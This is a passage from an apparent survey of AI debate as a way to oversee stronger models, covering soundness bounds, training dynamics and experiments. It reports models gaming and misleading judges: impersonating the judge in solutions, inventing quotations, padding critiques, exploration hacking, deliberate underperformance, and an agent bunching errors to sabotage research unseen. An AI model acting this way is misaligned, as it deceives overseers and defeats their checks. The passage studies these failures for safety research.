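The proof uses the liar's lottery. At the top level, the liar can choose a random sensitive block so that each sub-claim is false with probability at most $1/\rho$. It does the same one level down for each false sub-claim, and so on. At the bottom, each claim is reversed with probability at most $\rho^{-d}$, but the main answer always flips. A checker that asks about none of the reversed claims sees exactly what it saw before. If it asks $m$ questions, it meets a reversed claim with probability at most $m\rho^{-d}$ on average over the lottery, so for at least one placement of the reversals, its chance of detecting them is no higher than that.

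As Li and colleagues note, fractional block sensitivity multiplies in this way when functions are nested, and earlier results on composition had already shown this. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) also describes a method similar to Bob's. Its verifier reads each item independently, with probability equal to the item's hitting weight, and rejects if any item it reads differs from its expected value. It reads $\rho$ items on average and finds an error in any sensitive block with probability at least $1-1/e$ (about 63 percent). Bob picks only one item because the debate has to continue from that item.

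Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal, meaning that the bound applies to each particular argument and not just to the hardest argument of its kind. The protocol matches the lower bound only up to constants and the extra runs needed for high reliability, and only if all the splits are about equally sensitive. For an argument with sensitivities of 2, 2 and 12, the lower bound as stated is $2^3=8$, but a single sensitivity limit must be at least 12 to let the argument through, and a limit of 12 gives a catch rate of $12^{-3}$, or 1 in 1,728.

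The bound also assumes that the judgements at the bottom could have been different. It does not apply to the primality example, where arithmetic fixes every answer and a checker can run a fast test without asking about any interval. Such shortcuts are impossible when judgement is a black box. Since earlier theory about debate also treats people as a black box, Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption. The classical proofs for PSPACE relax it by using the structure of the computation they check, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do the same for human judgement, because it would take something like reading the code that produces it. They also suggest that Bob might exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, but they have no protocol that does.

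### Doing without the second debater

If Bob is only a calculation, it is unclear whether a debate needs him. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that it may not. They object that debate requires two systems with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which must be truthful. The last point overstates what the theorems assume, since they show that honest play wins but do not assume that anyone chooses it. Prover-estimator debate does require equal ability, but the protocol of Li and colleagues hardly does, because Bob needs no special knowledge.

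Chen and colleagues start from a complete, agreed procedure that asks for $\ell$ human judgements. They call it *$\epsilon$-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of those judgements change. (If a changed answer leads the procedure to ask different questions later, only further wrong answers to the new questions count as additional changes.) A single prover then convinces the verifier as follows:

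1. The prover carries out the procedure, predicts every human answer, and commits to the list of questions and answers with a hash tree, the device that Canetti and his co-authors used for rented servers.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a list matching this commitment, and that the procedure asks those questions and outputs "yes" when it receives those answers.
3. The verifier picks $2/\epsilon$ places in the list at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks a person whether the answers are right.

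If more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the answers are wrong, all the checks succeed with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^{2/\epsilon}$, which is below 14 percent, and repetition reduces this further. If fewer are wrong, the output is still correct because of robustness. With $\epsilon$ at 5 percent, a person answers 40 questions no matter how long the list is.

This is soundness in the traditional sense, in which the verifier is fixed and the guarantee does not depend on the quality of any opponent. The version described here holds only against provers that cannot break the cryptography. Another version holds against provers with unlimited computing power but needs more communication. It also needs more questions if later judgements depend on earlier ones.

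Robustness is a demanding condition. Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, so one bad passage is enough to change the verdict on the whole contract. They suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, might make many tasks robust, but they leave a formal account of it as an open problem. Redundancy would not help much with the contract, because even with five people judging each of 10,000 passages, changing three of the 50,000 answers could still reverse the verdict.

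They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method of this kind works for every procedure that consults a black box. As with the lower bound for debate, the reason is that the verifier has to check every answer if the output depends on all of them.

Li and colleagues point out that an $\epsilon$-robust procedure has a fractional block sensitivity of at most about $1/\epsilon$, since giving every answer the same hitting weight is enough. Their own measure allows unequal weights, which can greatly reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose a conclusion requires one essential fact and a majority of 999 studies, and that everything supports it. A wrong answer about the essential fact alone could overturn it, so a verifier that samples the 1,000 answers evenly needs about 4,600 checks for a 99 percent chance of catching a lie. The sensitivity is only about 3, because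 Bob can check the essential fact a third of the time, and 12 checks then give him the same chance.

The prover's work differs too. In a three-level argument where every true claim has 66 of its 99 sub-claims in its favour, about 0.5 percent of the 970,299 claims at the bottom would have to be wrong to overturn the top claim. Checking about 900 of them at random therefore gives a 99 percent chance of finding a wrong one, but the single prover must first answer all 970,299. In the debate, Alice answers 297 sub-claims per run, or about 87,000 over 293 runs. She can also work out how to split a claim as she goes, whereas Chen and colleagues require the full procedure at the start.

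Their other result does not require robustness, but assumes instead that the black box's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier compares them with the black box at one random point. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so one question exposes almost any false answer, even in a procedure that depends on every judgement. A database can be extended to such a polynomial. Human judgement is less promising, because the random point will usually not correspond to a question that a person could understand.

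## Whether training reaches the honest equilibrium

An equilibrium describes trained models only if training ends up near it. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would be stable around an honest equilibrium, but they also described how it could fail. Both agents learn to be honest and to point out flaws. With no lies left to practice on, they lose the ability to refute them. One agent then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

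### How honest play can wear away

The four-sub-claim game shows why an agent might forget. Once the claimant is honest, the challenger earns the same payoff whatever it checks, so training gives it no reason to keep checking carefully. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects one true argument in ten, so that an honest claimant wins 90 percent of the time. The claimant then does better by lying if the challenger checks some sub-claim less than a tenth of the time. The challenger can drift below that rate without reducing its own payoff while the claimant is still honest.

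If the judge never rejects a true argument, a flawed argument that the challenger never checks earns the claimant the same payoff as an honest one. The claimant then has no incentive to start lying, but a claimant that already lies has no incentive to stop until the challenger starts checking again. Honesty is the claimant's only equilibrium strategy in both versions. The claimant will therefore be honest if training settles at an equilibrium, but training may never settle.

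Irving and colleagues suggest training against a pool of opponents from different stages of training, so that the challenger keeps practising against dishonest debaters from earlier stages. They add that a pool may not work. It is also not always necessary, since the first AlphaGo system used one and later versions did not. Kirchner and colleagues similarly train their verifier on solutions from earlier provers.

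### What low regret guarantees

The standard theory of learning in games measures *regret*, which is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout, given what its opponent actually did. Suppose two players repeat a zero-sum game $T$ times and change their strategies as they learn. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be their average strategies, $U$ player 1's average payoff, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ their regrets per game. By the definition of regret,

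$$\max_x u_1(x,\bar y) = U + r_1, \qquad \min_y u_1(\bar x, y) = U - r_2.$$

These two payoffs differ by $r_1+r_2$, so neither player can gain more than that by switching away from its average strategy. If both regrets shrink to zero, the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

This also limits how often the claimant lies. Suppose the claimant lies with average probability $\lambda$ in the game where honesty wins 90 percent of the time. A challenger that checks the most likely place for a flaw keeps the claimant's win rate at or below $0.9 - 0.15\lambda$, while honesty would have secured 0.9. So $\lambda$ is at most $(r_1+r_2)/0.15$, and a combined regret of 0.01 allows lies in fewer than 7 percent of games. The bound weakens as arguments get longer. With $n$ equally suspicious sub-claims and a judge that never rejects a true argument, it becomes $n(r_1+r_2)$, so with 1,000 sub-claims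 the claimant could always lie even if combined regret were only 0.01.

The guarantee covers strategies averaged over training, and the current strategies may keep cycling. To play the average, a developer would have to store old versions of a model and pick one at random for each debate, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. Developers normally deploy a single version, usually a late one.

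### Games with too many strategies to list

Most low-regret algorithms calculate something for every available action, which is impossible when the actions are all the sentences a debater could write. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that each player has an oracle that can find the best reply to everything its opponent has done so far.

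Earlier work had shown that no efficient algorithm can turn exact best replies into low regret in every large game. Adding random noise to the payoffs before choosing the best reply avoids this problem. With $N$ possible actions, an existing algorithm that does this has a total regret that grows only as $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ over $T$ games. For messages of 1,000 bits, $\ln N$ is about 693, so reducing the regret per game to 0.01 would take about 7 million games, ignoring constant factors.

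Chen and colleagues add an algorithm that also controls *internal regret*, which is how much a player would have gained by switching from one particular action to another every time it played the first. Low internal regret leads to correlated equilibria in games that are not zero-sum, such as prover-verifier games. But every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so a prover and verifier with no regret may still be in a babbling equilibrium, where the prover's messages carry no information and the verifier ignores them.

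The oracle is a strong assumption for debate. When Alice hides a factor in one of 1,000 intervals, Bob's best reply is to name that interval, and nobody knows an efficient way to find it. A language model can replace the oracle only on questions where the model can find good replies.

Chen and colleagues tested whether noise helps the judge in a debate, using 100 reading-comprehension questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo played both debaters, who could see the passage, and the judge, who could not. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds. In some debates the researchers added noise to the scores that the judge reported to the debaters, made the debaters choose their words more randomly, or did both. The judge was right more often with both changes than with neither (p = 0.045 on a one-sided test). This is weak evidence, because the sample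 was small and the researchers made three comparisons. They also did not train the models, so the test could not show whether play would converge.

### Updating together, in turn, or after a best reply

A smaller version of the flaw-hiding game shows how the training schedule matters. The claimant must lie and has only two sub-claims. It puts the flaw in sub-claim 1 with probability $\tfrac12+x$, and the challenger checks that sub-claim with probability $\tfrac12+y$, so the challenger wins with probability $\tfrac12+2xy$. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. Suppose each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that helps it, so the challenger adds $hx$ to $y$ and the claimant subtracts $hy$ from $x$, for some small $h>0$.

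If both players step at once, $x^2+y^2$ grows by a factor of $1+h^2$ each step, so they spiral away from the equilibrium. With $h=0.1$ and a starting distance of 0.1, one of them reaches a probability of nearly 0 or 1 after about 320 steps. If they take turns and each sees the other's latest move, $x^2+y^2-hxy$ stays constant, so they circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps without converging.

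If the challenger instead finds its best reply after every step the claimant takes, it wins with probability $\tfrac12+|x|$, and the claimant moves steadily towards $x=0$. The challenger never stops switching between always checking sub-claim 1 and always checking sub-claim 2.

| How the players update | What happens in this game | What the method approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | They spiral outwards | Nash equilibrium, for average strategies and small steps |
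| In turn | They circle | Nash equilibrium, for average strategies |
| Challenger finds its best reply each time | Claimant settles, challenger keeps switching | The claimant's strategy when it leads |

When one player learns much faster than the other, the slower player learns roughly a Stackelberg leader's strategy, and the faster player's final strategy may be useless against any other opponent. For prover-estimator debate, this suggests training Bob almost to his best response after each small change to Alice. Users rely on Alice's answers, so it matters less if Bob never converges. Training Alice quickly and Bob slowly would instead approximate Bob committing first, which the theorem does not cover.

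Using a fast follower to reach a Stackelberg equilibrium depends on the game being zero-sum. If the follower is already playing its best reply, a small adjustment to that reply barely affects its own payoff. In a zero-sum game it therefore barely affects the leader's either, so the leader can ignore it. In a prover-verifier game, the same adjustment can greatly change the leader's payoff, but ordinary gradient training leaves it out. In Anil and colleagues' binary erasure channel, a prover that ignored the verifier's adjustments learned to send proofs, while one that anticipated them learned to send none.

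### Are some solution concepts easier to train?

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) offer one argument that training can reach the equilibrium of prover-estimator debate. Computers can solve *tabular* Stackelberg games, whose possibilities fit in a table, in time proportional to the table's size. They call this weak evidence because debate is not tabular. A table covering every possible 1,000-bit message would need $2^{1000}$ entries. They also suspect that gradient descent could be very slow, because a model may know something from many examples but need an enormous argument to justify it step by step.

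Dominance has a clearer advantage, because if honesty is a best reply to every opponent, no change in the opponent can make lying the better choice. That removes the cause of the 2018 cycle. In Li and colleagues' protocol, if the designers run Bob's sampling method as ordinary software, Alice faces a fixed environment. Training her is then standard reinforcement learning, with no equilibrium to find.

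Training could still fail, because honesty can be dominant even when the penalty for lying is small. In the example with a 1/64 chance of catching a wrong answer, a lying Alice has an even chance of winning 44 debates in a row, so the rewards for lying and honesty barely differ in a small batch. Dominance also compares complete strategies, whereas gradient descent changes a network in small steps. A half-learned honest argument that contains a mistake may lose to a polished lie, even if the finished honest argument would always win. Dominant strategies are probably easier to learn than other equilibrium strategies, other things being equal, but nobody has shown that honesty in debate is easy to learn.

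### Training language models to debate

Much of the early evidence comes from debates in which researchers assigned the sides. Arnesen, Rein and Michael found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that training debaters to win made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate, while training a lone model to persuade the judge brought no such benefit. Each debater had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so the experiment could show that honest arguments were more convincing, but not that debaters would choose to be honest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debaters likewise could not abandon the statement they were defending.

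Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the first debater, Alice, choose her answer. She solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob argues that her solution is wrong. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both roles and learns from both at once. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed and gives eight verdicts on each solution. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. The researchers use the correct answers only to measure the results.

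For comparison, they trained one model to convince the same judge without a critic, and another with rewards from the answer key:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who has read Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The larger difference came after the peak, when the model trained without a critic kept gaining reward but became less accurate. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 30 percent of the way through training it did so in about 90 percent of its solutions. Alice's accuracy in the debates stayed near its peak. This may be partly due to slower learning, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only about half of each batch to train Alice's solutions.

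Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycles by making each version of Alice debate slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. This is a sensible test, because players in a cycle would keep beating each other's recent versions without getting better overall. Alice improved until about 40 percent of the way through training and Bob until about 25 percent. After that, neither consistently beat the other's recent versions, and no clear cycle appeared. But the 2018 worry concerns a challenger with no lies to practise on, and Bob always had mistakes to find because Alice still got about a quarter of the problems wrong.

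### When the best reply is to mislead the judge

Before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of Bob's critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers think debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. Training had found Bob a good strategy for the game as the judge actually scored it, so better convergence would have made the problem worse.

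A limit of up to 150 words kept Alice's accuracy stable but prevented Bob from explaining subtle errors fully. Even with the limit, Bob did what his payoff rewarded. He had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded and sometimes complained about ambiguous wording instead. With a judge that could not reason before answering, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Adding a rebuttal from Alice made this weaker judge more reliable, though she also learned to use capital letters and accusations.

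In another experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's answers correctly, and he learned to do it well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly. He could recognise the truth, but the judge gave him a poor signal for learning to explain it. Similarly, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers.

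In a 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues trained a smaller model on easier mathematics problems. Its accuracy also rose, but its critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the starting model was already close to its limit at both solving those problems and judging solutions.

How much the critic needs to learn is less clear. In the 2026 post *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, the research group Arcadia Alignment replaced training with selection. For each of 28 coding, logic-puzzle and formal-proof problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. The researchers simulated a proposer that picks its best-scoring solution from a small sample, against a critic that picks its most damaging critique. This resembles the schedule in which the follower finds its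 best reply each time.

Adding a critic generally produced more accurate solutions than selecting for the judge's approval alone. Selecting the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made no significant difference. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, having a critic that did not learn was no better than having no critic, or was worse.

Both results could be right. A proposer that picks from a few samples on one problem has little chance to learn which errors a fixed critic misses. During long training it is trained against the same critic on thousands of problems, and a trick that works once will probably work again. Arcadia Alignment also notes that stronger pressure on the proposer might reveal a benefit from improving the critic, and that its sample could have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

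### Convergence in a safety case

Buhl and colleagues, all of them at the UK AI Security Institute, set out what a developer would have to prove before relying on debate training. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. It rests on four claims:

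1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. The error rate stays low after deployment.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The theorems about debate mainly concern the second claim. To support the first, the developer needs a proof that suitable models of a practical size exist, and evidence that training has stopped improving them. But training can stall at a *local* equilibrium, where neither player can gain from a small change in strategy, though a large change would help. A flat reward curve, or a cross-play test like the one used by Kenton and colleagues, cannot rule this out.

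Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training will not reinforce it. If Bob never uses a certain counterargument, for example, the debate could look like an equilibrium even though he has a better reply. They ask for an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up substantial rewards. One proposal is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her, much as Anil and colleagues attacked a frozen verifier. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Bob probably wasn't avoiding a much better strategy. This test works only if the extra training makes Bob explore, and it may not. Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to get a robust guarantee. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found signs in small models that weak judges and long debates make it harder for training to remove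 deliberate underperformance.

Even a proof that the equilibrium is honest would leave much of the safety case unfinished. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, but the agent will learn any mistake that its human judges make consistently. The equilibrium also describes behaviour only on the training questions, and the agent may behave differently after deployment, so they propose continuing the debates and retraining throughout deployment.

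The fourth claim depends on the setting, in which the agent works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours, returns something like a research paper, and then starts afresh. Another version of the model checks the paper through repeated debates, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every debate. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and argue that sabotage would take more errors than the agent can make in one session.

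A low average error rate does not rule out sabotage within a single session. Suppose a session has 500 actions, 1 percent of all actions are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If errors were independent, 50 in one session would almost never happen. But the same average allows one session in ten to contain 50 bad actions and the other nine none, and an agent that wanted to do harm would bunch its errors this way. The developer therefore needs a limit on errors within each session, but the soundness bound for prover-estimator debate is an average over questions.

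Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques, and their sketch does not cover settings where a few errors could be catastrophic. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater whose answers are correct can still pursue other aims by choosing which true things to tell the judge.
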